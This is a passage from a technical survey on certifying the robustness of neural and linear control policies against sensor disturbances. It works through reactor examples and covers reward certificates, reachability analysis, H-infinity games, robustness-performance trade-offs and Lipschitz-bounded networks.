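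Li and colleagues assume that the opponent falsifies only the first reading. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues shows that spreading the errors over the episode cannot produce a worse guaranteed bound. Without that result, the assumption would be a serious restriction.

The experiments compare policies trained with different degrees of risk aversion. In one, a policy decides when to repair a machine that wears out, with a penalty of 2 for an early repair and 5 for one after a breakdown. Moderately risk-averse training generally gave higher certified rewards than ordinary training, especially for large disturbance budgets, but very strong risk aversion lowered them again. The risk-averse policy repairs at an earlier stage of wear, so a somewhat wrong reading is less likely to change its decision. If it repairs far too early, the penalties for extra repairs outweigh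 the benefit of robustness. The pattern was the same in cart-pole and in a simulated moon landing.

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) takes a user-set limit on how much value the policy may lose and searches for the largest change in the sensor's error probabilities that keeps the loss below this limit. A POMDP is a decision process in which the policy receives only imperfect readings of the state. The method needs a full model of the plant and the sensor, but it covers policies with memory. Because the disturbance is a change in how often each reading occurs, the result does not translate directly into a bound ε on the size of an error.

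### Bounding the reward with a learned model

Kumar and colleagues need no model of the plant because their proof relies on the noise that the policy adds to its readings. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, learn a model of the plant and add no smoothing noise. Their method, CAROL, tracks a box of possible states through the control loop. It starts from one state, widens it by ε into a box of readings, and passes that box through the policy to get a box of actions. It then passes the states and actions through the learned model, widens the result by the model's estimated error, and repeats. CAROL adds up the lowest possible reward at each step to get a lower bound for the run, then averages this bound over random starting states and random plant noise.

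In the paper's example, the state starts at 1, the next state is s + a plus zero-mean noise, the reward is s + a, and the policy is a = s. With exact readings, the expected total reward over two steps is 6. If each reading may be wrong by up to 0.5, the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward and the next state (leaving out the noise) both lie between 1.5 and 2.5. The second reading then lies between 1 and 3, and the second reward between 2.5 and 5.5. Adding the lower bounds on the two rewards gives a certified total of 4.

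This bound is exact because every error pushes all the later quantities in the same direction. Feedback that corrects errors is harder to bound this way. For the example plant with k = 0.7, a plain box method treats the state and the reading as unrelated, although the reading depends on the state. If the state is within w of the target, the method's bound on the next state's distance from the target is 1.2·w + 0.7·(w + ε) = 1.9·w + 0.7·ε. Starting on target with ε = 1, this gives 0.7 after one step, 4.6 after three and 476 after ten, whereas the true bound is 1.4. Methods that track how the quantities depend on one another, as CARRL does inside the network, avoid some of this growth, and CAROL uses one such method for its final certificates.

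Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated walking and running robots with continuous actions. They trained against errors of up to 0.05 or 0.075 on each sensor (an ℓ∞ bound), but certified against errors of only up to 1/255, about 0.004. CAROL's certified rewards were consistently higher than those of the other methods, including RADIAL-PPO, a 2021 method that trains against a bound on the worst one-step loss. But its certificates became weak at 10 steps for the four-legged Ant and at 20 steps for HalfCheetah, while episodes normally last up to 1,000 steps.

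Policies can do much better under attack than their certificates guarantee. Under attack with errors of up to 0.05, CAROL's average reward on Ant fell only from 5,697 to 5,362, while the reward of the method it builds on fell from 4,052 to 406. On the two-legged Walker2d, CAROL's reward under attack was 3,774, lower than the 4,444 of an earlier robust method by Zhang and colleagues.

Confidence in a CAROL certificate also decreases as the horizon grows. The theorem subtracts two terms from the average certified reward, one for sampling error and one, (1 − (1 − δ)^T)·C, for the chance that the model's error exceeds its estimate. Here T is the number of steps, C is a constant, and δ is the probability that the error exceeds its estimate at one step. The experiments used δ = 0.1, so the second term is 65% of C after 10 steps and 88% after 20. The paper's charts show the average certified rewards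 before these subtractions.

### From reward to temperature

A reward certificate can bound the physical state, but usually only weakly. Suppose the reactor's reward is −x² per step and a certificate guarantees an average total of at least −10 over 100 steps. A run that ever reaches 5 degrees off target has a total of −25 or lower. The probability of such a run is therefore at most 40%, since otherwise the average would fall below −10. If the reward also included positive bonuses, even this bound would not follow, because a bonus can offset the penalty for a large deviation.

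The link is much closer in cart-pole, where the reward counts the steps until failure, so a full score means that the state stayed within its limits throughout.

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers any yes-or-no property of the episode, so it can also be applied directly to the state, for example to the property that the reactor never went 5 degrees off target. Suppose this property holds in at least 99.9% of runs with noise but no attack. Establishing that at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 runs without a failure. For B = σ, the property is then guaranteed to hold with probability at least 98.2% under attack.

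The remaining weakness is that the guarantee shrinks as runs get longer. A thermometer that always reads 0.1 degrees high uses a budget of 0.1·√T over T steps. With σ = 1 degree, that budget is 1 after 100 steps, which gives the 98.2% above. After 1,000 steps it is 3.2, and the guarantee drops to 47%, even if 99.9% of the undisturbed runs still stay within 5 degrees. After a week of one-minute steps it is 10, and the guarantee is practically zero. For the linear controller with k = 0.7 and no added noise, the proof in the first section shows that the same reactor stays within 0.14 degrees of its target indefinitely.

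## Why a certificate for each action does not bound the loop

Proving something about one decision of a network is much easier than proving something about the plant it controls. It is therefore tempting to build a guarantee for a whole run out of certificates for its single steps. The argument would go like this:

1. At every step, no allowed sensor disturbance can change the action by more than δ.
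2. Small errors in the action cause only small errors in the state.
3. So the disturbed trajectory stays close to the undisturbed one.

Bound propagation and smoothing can certify each action against a bounded sensor disturbance, but the effect of that disturbance on the states also depends on the plant, which the certificate does not include.

The policy u = −y is a simple test case because its action changes by exactly as much as the reading does, so δ = ε in every state. In the test, this policy controls the example plant with three different growth factors a. The plant starts on target, and every reading is too high by ε.

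| a | Factor per step, a − 1 | State error after 10 steps | After 100 steps | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.25ε | 1.25ε | 1.25ε |
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 6.5ε | 10ε | 10ε |
| 2.1 | 1.1 | 15.9ε | 138,000ε | no limit |

The policy and its certificate are the same in all three rows. The loop with a = 2.1 is unstable, but a test that starts exactly on target with exact readings would not reveal this. The loop with a = 1.9 is stable and would pass ordinary tests, yet it turns a one-degree reading error into a ten-degree temperature error. As a approaches 2 from below, the temperature error grows without bound while the loop remains stable.

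A certificate for each action does not account for how fast the loop pulls two nearby states together. Suppose that with exact readings one step never multiplies the distance between two states by more than λ, and that an action error of δ moves the next state by at most δ. If D is the distance between the disturbed and the undisturbed state, then D(t+1) ≤ λ·D(t) + δ. For λ below 1, D stays below δ/(1 − λ), so per-action certificates do bound the loop once the factor 1/(1 − λ) is included. For λ above 1, the bound grows exponentially. λ depends on both the plant and the policy, so analyzing the network alone cannot determine it. Yang and colleagues say that earlier certified methods avoided this problem through simplifications, such as certifying only "one-shot interactions".

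### The case where it works

A certificate for each action does bound the loop when the policy chooses from a finite set of actions and the plant is deterministic. Suppose a disturbed and an undisturbed run start in the same state, and at each step a certificate proves that no allowed reading changes the action. Whenever the runs are in the same state, both take the same action, and the plant moves both to the same next state. By induction, they are in the same state at every step.

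The state error is then zero for any plant, including one with a = 2.1. Checking this takes little computation, because one undisturbed run visits every state that needs a certificate. If the plant is random, the same reasoning works for each fixed sequence of random events, but every state those events could produce needs a certificate. If the policy acts on its last few readings, the certificate has to allow for errors in all of them.

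### Four ways it breaks

A single uncertified state can be enough to make the loop unstable. Suppose the reactor (a = 1.2) has only three settings, which cool by one degree per step, do nothing, or heat by one degree. Beyond 5 degrees off target, the 20% growth per step exceeds one degree, so even full cooling cannot bring the reactor back. At 4 degrees the policy cools and the deviation falls to 3.8. If a false reading makes the policy heat just once instead, the deviation jumps to 5.8 and keeps growing under full cooling, to 5.96, then 6.15. Certificates for the other 999 steps of the run don't help, because they cover states that the reactor no longer visits. If 98.4% of actions were certified, as in the Bank Heist experiment, a run of 1,000 steps would have 16 uncertified ones. With two possible actions at each, there are already 65,536 different runs, before counting any uncertified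 states along the new ones.

With continuous actions, a certificate almost always allows a small change in the action. After one step, the disturbed state can therefore differ slightly from the certified state, so the induction over time steps fails. Certificates would have to cover neighbourhoods of states large enough to contain every state the disturbed plant reaches.

Testers also certify only a sample of states. If they draw 10,000 states independently from ordinary runs and can certify every one, the true share of uncertifiable states could still be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence). Up to 30% of 1,000-step runs could then include at least one such state.

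Finally, the confidence level of a smoothing certificate applies only to a single step. At 99.9% confidence per step, the probability that all the certificates hold over 1,000 independent steps is about 37%. If the steps are not independent, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 100% (1,000 × 0.1%). This problem is the easiest to fix, because the number of samples needed grows only logarithmically as the allowed failure probability shrinks. About two-thirds more samples per step would raise the confidence to 99.999% per step and at least 99% for the whole run.

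### Following every action an attacker can cause

In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) deal with uncertified states for finite sets of actions by following every run that the attacker could cause. They aim to prove that the plant never enters an unsafe state, such as a collision, and do not consider reward. Their test case is a simulated car on a road with other vehicles. One network estimates the positions of the nearest vehicles from an image, and a Q-network uses these positions to choose an action.

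Given an image and a bound ε on the disturbance to each pixel (ℓ∞), the TASC algorithm first bounds the estimated positions over all permitted images. It then bounds the value of each action over that range of positions and lists every action that could have the highest value. TASC simulates each listed action, using separate branches if there are several, and repeats these steps at every new state until the horizon. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, it tries the next larger ε from a fixed schedule. Otherwise it returns the last ε that passed.

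The result is sound if the lists are complete, because every run the attacker can cause is then a branch of the tree. The method needs a known starting state and a deterministic simulator that can start from any state, but it doesn't need the plant's equations.

The tree can become too large to search. With five actions, 15 steps allow about 30 billion runs. In the experiments, TASC explored under 5% of the tree for a horizon of 5 steps, under 0.01% for 10 steps and under 0.001% for 15, though even 15 steps is short for a drive. Neither ordinary training nor standard training against simulated attacks gave a meaningful certified ε, while networks trained against provable bounds did better.

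Wu and colleagues present this as the first way to certify the safety of such two-part policies when an adversary disturbs their inputs. For low-dimensional plants with known equations, researchers had already included bounded sensor error in a different kind of analysis, which also handles continuous actions.

### Carrying a set of states around the loop

At each step, reachability analysis computes a set that is certain to contain every state the plant could be in, so one run of the analysis covers infinitely many disturbance sequences. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, no allowed disturbance can take the plant there within the horizon.

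*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm for linear plants with neural policies. As an example, suppose the reactor (a = 1.2) starts on target with ε = 1. Its policy is a very small network, u = −0.5·y − 0.4·max(y, 0), which cools harder than it heats.

1. Widen the set of states by ε to get all possible readings. The set {0} becomes the interval from −1 to 1.
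2. Enclose the network between two straight lines over these readings. Here max(y, 0) lies between 0.5·y and 0.5·y + 0.5, so the action lies between −0.7·y − 0.2 and −0.7·y.
3. Insert the lines into the plant equation and write the reading as x + v. The next state lies between 0.5·x − 0.7·v − 0.2 and 0.5·x − 0.7·v.
4. Find the smallest and largest values over all states in the set and all allowed v. Everett and colleagues use a linear program for this, or a formula when the set is simple. The result is the interval from −0.9 to 0.7.
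5. Start again with the new interval.

The exact answer after one step is −0.9 to 0.5, so the computed set is safe but slightly too large.

Keeping x in the formula in step 3 lets the plant's growth of 1.2·x and the policy's correction of −0.7·x combine into 0.5·x, which the plain box method from the previous section cannot do. Everett and colleagues tested joint analysis of the network and the plant on a plant with a position and a velocity. Two methods that analysed the network and the plant separately had over-approximation errors of 654,556 and 70,218, while the joint analysis had an error of 1,590 and took 0.017 seconds. Splitting the starting set into 16 parts reduced the error to 34 and took 0.26 seconds. They also applied joint analysis to a six-state quadrotor model with several sources of noise, and to a plant with 270 states.

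### Why the sets grow too large

Repeating the five steps for the reactor shows how the error builds up.

| Steps | Computed interval | Exact interval | Excess width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.90 to 0.70 | −0.90 to 0.50 | 14% |
| 2 | −1.51 to 1.05 | −1.17 to 0.85 | 26% |
| 3 | −1.91 to 1.22 | −1.32 to 1.10 | 30% |
| Limit | −2.72 to 1.44 | −1.67 to 1.29 | 41% |

Each round starts from a set that is already too large, and the two straight lines fit the network less well over a larger set. In this example the excess levels off because the loop is strongly stable. The excess would disappear if the algorithm split the readings at zero, because the network is a straight line on each side of zero.

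With several states there is a second source of error, called the wrapping effect. If a plant rotates its two states by 45 degrees at every step, the true set never changes size. But a box drawn around a rotated box is 41% wider than the original, so drawing a new box at every step makes the computed set 32 times too wide after ten steps.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes two ways to organise the computation. One can apply a one-step bound T times, or write out T copies of the loop as a single large network and bound that once. The second takes more computation but keeps the links between steps, so the rotations in the example would cancel out. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, combine the two in a tool called CLIPPER, which works step by step and bounds several steps as a single network only where the check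 fails. If the result is still too loose, it splits the problem, either at a neuron or by cutting the set of states in two at some intermediate step. On two test loops with 96 pieces each, cuts at intermediate steps gave final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than cutting only the starting set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) adds a backward computation that finds states certain to reach the goal.

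In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) work backwards from the end of the horizon on a grid over the state space, which avoids enclosing a set again at every step. For each grid point they compute how close the worst sequence of sensor errors can bring the plant to an obstacle. To handle a neural policy, they use the network verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the action at each point over all permitted readings, then assume the worst action within these bounds. This slightly overstates what sensor errors can do, so the result errs on the safe side, apart from the grid's numerical error.

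The method was compared with NNV 2.0, a set-based tool that draws a new box at every step. In the test, a rover drives at one metre per second towards a goal with one obstacle in the way. Its position readings may be wrong by up to 0.5 metres in each direction and its heading by up to 0.1 radians. The table gives the volume, in m²·rad, of starting states from which each method cannot rule out a collision.

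| Horizon | Grid method | NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

Both columns grow partly because sensor errors really can do more harm over a longer time. The ratio rises because over-approximation accumulates. At 2.5 seconds, the set-based tool rules out 29% of the states in the test area, and the grid method rules out 9%.

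Random testing can miss collisions that sensor errors could cause. For a rover with a conventional predictive controller, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from every grid point with random sensor errors. For many starting states, these runs produced no collision even though the grid method found a sequence of errors that leads to one.

### From a finite horizon to an unlimited one

A reachability result normally holds only until the end of its horizon. An invariant set gives a guarantee with no time limit, because a plant that cannot leave the set in one step can never leave it. The interval from −1.4 to 1.4 in the first section's proof was invariant. For the reactor with the small network, let S be the interval from −2.8 to 1.5. One round of the algorithm gives −2.78 to 1.47, which lies inside S, so a reactor that starts in S stays there indefinitely under any sensor errors up to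 one degree. Because the proof analyses only one step, over-approximation does not accumulate. A longer computation can also give an indefinite guarantee. If the set at step 50 fits inside the set at step 40, the plant keeps passing through the sets for steps 40 to 49 forever.

Invariant sets are harder to find in higher dimensions. In the rotating plant, the rotation carries part of every box outside that box, though a disc would be invariant. So researchers usually look for a region of the form V(x) ≤ ρ, where V is an energy-like function that suits the plant. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) describes how to check such a region with α,β-CROWN. The verifier must prove that whenever V(x) ≤ ρ and the disturbance is within its bound, V is also at most ρ at the next step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*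 (2026), a tutorial, gives a general theorem of this kind for disturbances bounded at every step.

### How large the verified loops are

Among the reachability results from 2025 and 2026 that include sensor disturbance, the largest plants seem to be those of Lin and colleagues, which have three states. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition with larger loops, but there the network receives the true state.

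| Loop | States | Horizon | Computing time | Sensor disturbance | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rover in the dark | 3 | 5 s | about 30 min | grows to 0.5 m and 0.1 rad | Lin and colleagues |
| Taxiing aircraft | 3 | 20 s | at most 2 s | position and heading | Lin and colleagues |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 steps | 3.5 s | none | Akinwande and colleagues |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s, 500 steps | 227 s | none | Sasaki and colleagues |
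| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s, 50 steps | 33 s | none | Sasaki and colleagues |

In the rover example, the reading errors grow for as long as the headlights are off. Lin and colleagues used the analysis to derive how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state. In the aircraft example, a network estimates position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula computes the steering. The proof assumes, without examining the network, that the estimation errors stay within limits that cover 99.68% of the errors in a set of test images, so roughly one image in 300 would fall outside the guarantee.

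Grids do not scale to larger plants. With 100 points per state, three states need a million grid points and twelve need 10²⁴. The set-based tools can handle twelve states, but not reliably. On the twelve-state quadrotor, CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set a hundred times smaller in each direction. For cart-pole, CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank the starting set to 40% of its original width in each direction. No tool has solved the four-state spacecraft docking problem, where simulated runs look stable but the computed set "explodes over time".

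All the networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons. How a network was trained can matter more than its size. CORA needed 412 seconds for a navigation policy trained with standard reinforcement learning, but 2.3 seconds for one of the same size trained on whole sets of states.

In principle, the widening in step 1 of the algorithm above is enough to add sensor disturbance to these loops. But wider readings loosen the bounds on the network at every later step, and several of these loops are already at the limit of what the tools can prove with exact readings.

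## Training against a worst-case opponent and its cost in ordinary performance

The tools in the previous section check a policy after training. Another approach trains the policy against an opponent that learns to find the worst-case disturbances. The idea comes from H-infinity control, whose Riccati equations also solve a game between the controller and the disturbance.

### H-infinity control as a game

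In this game the controller picks the action u and an opponent picks a disturbance d. Each step adds x² + u² to the controller's penalty and γ²·d² to the opponent's, so γ sets how heavily disturbances are penalized. The H-infinity bound holds if, starting on target, the controller's total penalty never exceeds the opponent's, whatever disturbances the opponent picks. The total of x² + u² is then at most γ² times the total of d².

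If the example plant has accurate readings and the opponent pushes the reactor directly, then x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) + d(t). Lee and colleagues, whose 2023 paper supplied the earlier average-cost formula, solve such games with a single Riccati equation that accounts for both players. For γ = 2, it gives the controller k = 0.995. The opponent's best reply is d = 0.25·x, which pushes the reactor further in the direction it is already off.

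The solution to the Riccati equation, 2.19, also supplies the proof. Let V = 2.19·x². For a given state, the quantity V(next) + x² + u² − 4·d² is a parabola in d. It opens downwards because 2.19 is less than γ² = 4, and its peak, at d = 0.25·x, is exactly the current V. For every push d, therefore,

V(next) + x² + u² − 4·d² ≤ V(now).

Summing over all steps cancels the intermediate values of V and leaves

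total of (x² + u²) ≤ 4·(total of d²) + 2.19·x(0)².

The inequality holds for each push separately, so it holds whether the opponent plans ahead, reacts to the state or pushes at random. For γ below 1.56, no controller can guarantee the inequality, and as γ approaches 1.56, the best k approaches 1.2.

### The same game with neural networks

For nonlinear plants, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation replaces the Riccati equation, and it is usually too hard to solve. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead trains both players, a protagonist policy that maximises a discounted reward and an adversary policy that minimises it.

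*Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (Lee and Lee, 2025) uses the H-infinity payoff for this game, which is the policy's cost minus η² times the squared disturbance, where η plays the role of γ. Gradient steps train the policy to lower this payoff and the adversary to raise it. The algorithm also raises η when the estimated payoff is positive and lowers it when the payoff is negative, so it searches for the smallest η at which the payoff is not positive.

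The game's solution is a saddle point, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The guarantee needs only that no opponent does better against the final policy than the final adversary does. In the linear game this is proven, because the opponent's payoff is a downward-opening parabola in the disturbance and the adversary plays its peak. With neural networks, the evidence for it is that gradient ascent stopped finding a better adversary. So Lee and Lee's bound, that the cost is at most η² times the disturbance energy, holds for the two trained networks playing each other.

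This kind of training can fail to expose a false bound, even on the example plant. With k = 1.0, the true worst-case gain from pushes to the pair (x, u) is 1.77. Suppose someone claims 1.7 and tests it with an opponent d = m·x that learns m, starting from x = 1. Without pushes, the total of x² + u² − 1.7²·d² is 2.08. If learning stops at m = 0.5, the total is 2.5, which is consistent with the claim because the bound allows a fixed amount for the starting state. At m = 0.8, x never shrinks and the total grows without limit, which disproves the claim.

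### The quadrotor test

Lee and Lee tested their method on a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. The policy received position, velocity and attitude errors from the last four time steps and set the speeds of the four motors, while the adversary applied forces along three axes. The cost function summed squared position, velocity and tilt errors, with a constant bonus for each step and a large penalty for flipping or moving more than five metres from the target.

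The experiment compared the new method, RDDPG, with four standard algorithms, which trained in random wind of up to 5 m/s because stronger wind produced no usable policies. The test used random horizontal wind and 500 episodes. The table shows averages over three flight paths for RDDPG and two of the standard algorithms, DDPG and SAC. Lower costs are better.

| Wind up to | Cost, RDDPG | Cost, DDPG | Cost, SAC | Position error, RDDPG | Position error, DDPG |
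| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m/s | −9.08 | −7.60 | −8.15 | 0.17 m | 0.12 m |
| 10 m/s | −8.90 | −7.34 | −7.55 | 0.18 m | 0.15 m |
| 15 m/s | −8.34 | −5.90 | −3.29 | 0.22 m | 0.23 m |
| 20 m/s | −4.76 | −0.12 | 0.43 | 0.22 m | 0.36 m |

RDDPG had the lowest cost at every wind speed, and its advantage grew as the wind strengthened. DDPG followed the target more closely than RDDPG in light wind, though Lee and Lee infer from its higher cost that it tilted and oscillated more. The comparison at 20 m/s may overstate RDDPG's advantage, because the other methods had trained at only a quarter of that wind speed.

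These results measure performance in random wind, and nobody trained a new adversary against the finished policy. Lee and Lee also report an "average H∞ norm", the ratio of cost to squared disturbance averaged over the episodes. But an H∞ norm is a maximum, and an average over random winds is weak evidence of its value. On one path at 20 m/s, DDPG even had the better ratio, 77 against 140. The experiment also doesn't test sensor disturbance, because the adversary only pushed the quadrotor and didn't change its readings.

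### Where policy search earns a guarantee

For linear plants, the problem of finding the best controller provably has no poor local minima when the controller measures the full state, even though the H-infinity norm is not convex in the controller's parameters. The proof uses a hidden convexity that appears when the certificate (the 2.19 above, or a matrix for larger plants) becomes an extra variable. A suitable change of variables then turns the set of controllers, certificates and achievable bounds into a convex set.

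An algorithm also has to keep its intermediate controllers robust, because otherwise a disturbance could destabilise the plant during learning. In the related problem that *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) studies, the objective does not grow without bound at the edge of the set of robust controllers, so a poorly chosen update could leave the set. The paper proves that its updates stay inside the set, and gives the first model-free policy gradient method that provably solves the problem with finitely many samples.

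Wang and Tang (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings*, minimise the H-infinity norm directly for controllers of the form u = K·x with exact readings of x. Their algorithm needs only the norm's value at each K it tests. At each step, it compares the norms after small changes to K in a random direction and its opposite, then moves K in the direction that gave the lower norm. A penalty keeps K near a reference point, which the algorithm updates from time to time.

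The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final controller is within ε of the best possible norm after about

(n_u·n_x/ε³)·ln(1/(ε·δ))

evaluations, up to a constant, where n_u is the number of actuators and n_x the number of states. Halving ε takes at least eight times as many evaluations. Earlier work had bounded only the effort needed to reach a nearly stationary point, which need not have a nearly optimal norm. The proof also shows that, with the same probability, every controller tried along the way stabilises the plant. The algorithm must start from a stabilising K, though, and the norm values must be exact. On a real plant one would have to estimate the norms from data, a case that Wang and Tang leave for later.

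Soleymani and Jaillet treat the harder case in which the controller receives partial and disturbed readings. They show that the controller reached by a nearly stalled search is nearly optimal, and they also give a method that uses the convex set directly. This method approximates the best bound by bisection, using convex optimisation to test whether each guessed bound is achievable. For the continuous-time reactor whose best bound was 1.63, it would take 11 tests, plus a final one that produces the controller, to come within 0.01. The method needs the plant model, and Soleymani and Jaillet note that classical methods already solve that case. They leave open whether standard algorithms for the step-by-step search stay in the region where their error bound applies.

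### Optimising the average reproduces thin margins

The value of these guarantees depends on what the search minimises. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) used policy search to minimise average cost on a discrete-time version of Doyle's LQG example. They ran 100 steps of gradient ascent on a four-parameter policy from each of 30,000 random starting points and kept the best result. They computed the expected reward and its gradient exactly, so there was no sampling error.

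The best policy's LQG cost was 8.3% higher than the optimal controller's. Its loop is stable only if the actuator's true strength is between 0.963 and 1.011 times the value in the model. For the optimal controller the range is narrower, from 0.980 to 1.0007. An actuator 1.1% too strong, or a sensor that reads 1.1% too high, would therefore destabilise the learned loop. More training would bring the policy closer to the optimal controller, which has an even smaller upper margin.

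To improve stability margins, Venkataraman and Seiler add random perturbations at the plant's input during training. This widened the margins on Doyle's example and on a simplified model of a flexible body. Larger perturbations give larger margins but worse average performance, and the method doesn't by itself guarantee a margin.

### The price on the example plant

The example plant shows how much average performance a designer gives up. Suppose the sensors are exact, random pushes with variance 1 act on the reactor, and the cost is the long-run average of x² + u². For a given k, this cost is (1 + k²)/(1 − (1.2 − k)²).

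Lee and colleagues also add an opponent that sees the state and the random push before choosing its own push. In the table's last column, the opponent's pushes have an average square of at most 1.86, so they are somewhat stronger than the random noise.

| γ in the game | Best k | Amplification of sensor errors | Cost, random pushes only | Cost, with the opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 0.79 | 1.34 | 1.95 | 13.8 |
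| 3 | 0.87 | 1.30 | 1.97 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 2.08 | 12.3 |
| 1.56 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 2.44 | 13.6 |

The first gains in robustness add little to the ordinary cost. Raising k from 0.79 to 0.87 adds 1% to that cost and reduces the amplification by 3%, while raising k from 1.0 to 1.2 adds 17% and reduces the amplification by only 4%. Against this opponent k = 1.0 is best, and k = 1.2 would be best only against an opponent so strong that the random pushes no longer mattered.

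The low initial price follows from an exact formula in Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*. For the example plant it reads

extra cost = 2.95·(k − 0.79)²/(1 − (1.2 − k)²).

The extra cost grows with the square of k's distance from 0.79, the value that minimizes cost, while the amplification falls in proportion to that distance. Robustness therefore worsens ordinary performance here, though it did not have to in the finite-action setting of Li, Zhang and colleagues.

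### What makes a plant expensive to protect

For larger plants, Lee and colleagues bound the extra cost from both sides. If σ² is the variance of the random pushes and γ is large enough, the extra cost is

- at most a constant times σ²/(γ⁴·ν)
- at least a constant times σ²·η²/γ⁴

The constants depend on other properties of the plant. ν is the smallest singular value of the controllability Gramian, a matrix that measures how far the actuators can move the state in each direction, so a small ν means they can hardly move it in some direction. η (unrelated to the η of the quadrotor game) is the largest singular value of the same kind of matrix for the ordinary optimal loop, with the disturbances in place of the actuators. It is large when disturbances can easily move the state of that loop.

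Because of the factor γ⁴, the extra cost falls quickly as the requirement loosens. On the example plant, doubling γ from 3 to 6 cuts it from 0.020 to 0.0011. The extra cost also depends on the actuator. If the reactor's heater had half its strength, so that the plant received 0.5·u instead of u, designing for γ = 3 would raise the ordinary cost by 27% instead of 1%. A designer who finds the increase too large may therefore do better to buy a stronger actuator than to keep adjusting the controller.

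In these bounds the opponent pushes the plant, and protection against pushes does not always protect against false sensor readings. On the example plant it does, because raising k as far as 1.2 reduces the effects of both. In a stable reactor with a = 0.8, however, k = 0.46 gives the best ordinary performance and k = 0.8 best resists pushes, but moving from 0.46 to 0.8 raises the amplification of sensor errors from 0.70 to 0.80. If the threat is to the sensors, the designer therefore has to let the opponent disturb the sensor readings.

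Lee and colleagues' general formulation allows this, but its solution requires solving several coupled equations, and they know of no numerical method that provably does so. Their alternating scheme works well in practice. They also bound how much ordinary performance is lost by making state estimation robust. This bound replaces the controllability Gramian with the observability Gramian, which measures how strongly each direction of the state shows up in the readings. In their simulations, the loss was even larger when controllability and observability were both poor.

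### Accurate estimators trust their sensors

The same choice arises in setting how much weight a controller gives to noisy readings when it estimates the state. Suppose the reactor's true deviation has variance 1, the thermometer adds random noise of variance 1, and the estimate is L times the reading. The mean squared error is lowest at L = 0.5, where it is 0.50, and rises to 0.52 at L = 0.4. If an attacker can also shift the reading by up to 0.5 degrees after seeing the noise, L = 0.4 gives the lower error, 0.79 compared with 0.84 for L = 0.5.

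Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, study this problem for a sequence of readings whose errors have a combined ℓ2 norm of at most ε. The damage grows with ε and with the size of the estimator's gains. A plant with poor observability is more exposed to false data because its different states produce nearly the same readings, so the estimator needs large gains. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm provably finds the most damaging error exactly for any linear estimator and any sequence of readings, a guarantee that the adversary in neural training lacks. Training against this attacker is a convex problem, so gradient descent with suitable step sizes reaches the best linear estimator.

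*Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves a strict version of the trade-off for a different kind of disturbance, a change in the variance of the sensor noise. It measures an estimator's sensitivity by how fast its error grows with that variance. Among linear filters with constant gain, the smallest achievable sensitivity can be reduced only with a larger error under normal conditions. The Kalman filter, which is the most accurate, is also the most sensitive filter on this trade-off curve. In the one-reading example, if the thermometer's noise variance is 4 instead of 1, the error is 1.25 for L = 0.5 and 1.00 for L = 0.4.

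They also simulated a vehicle that follows a path using position estimates from a camera. The controller with the Kalman filter followed the path better under the expected noise, but the controller with a more cautious filter did better when the noise variance was 25 times higher. Non-Gaussian camera errors from a driving simulator in clear and rainy weather produced the same trade-off across six filters. They point out that their sensitivity measure describes the average effect of noisier readings. A filter that scores well on it therefore still has no bound on the effect of a single worst-case error.

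## Lipschitz-constrained policies

Training against an opponent discourages a network from reacting too strongly to its sensor readings, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on how strongly the network can react. Designers can instead build the network so that, however it is trained, its Lipschitz constant never exceeds a limit L. This constant is the most that the network's output can change per unit change in its input. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, so designers work with upper bounds.

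### Building the bound into the layers

An ordinary network alternates between linear layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix W and add a constant, and layers of units that apply a simple function such as max(·, 0). The units never increase the distance between two inputs. A weight matrix multiplies that distance by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, which is its largest singular value, so the product of the spectral norms is a Lipschitz bound for the network. If every spectral norm is 1, the network has Lipschitz bound 1, and multiplying its output by L gives it bound L.

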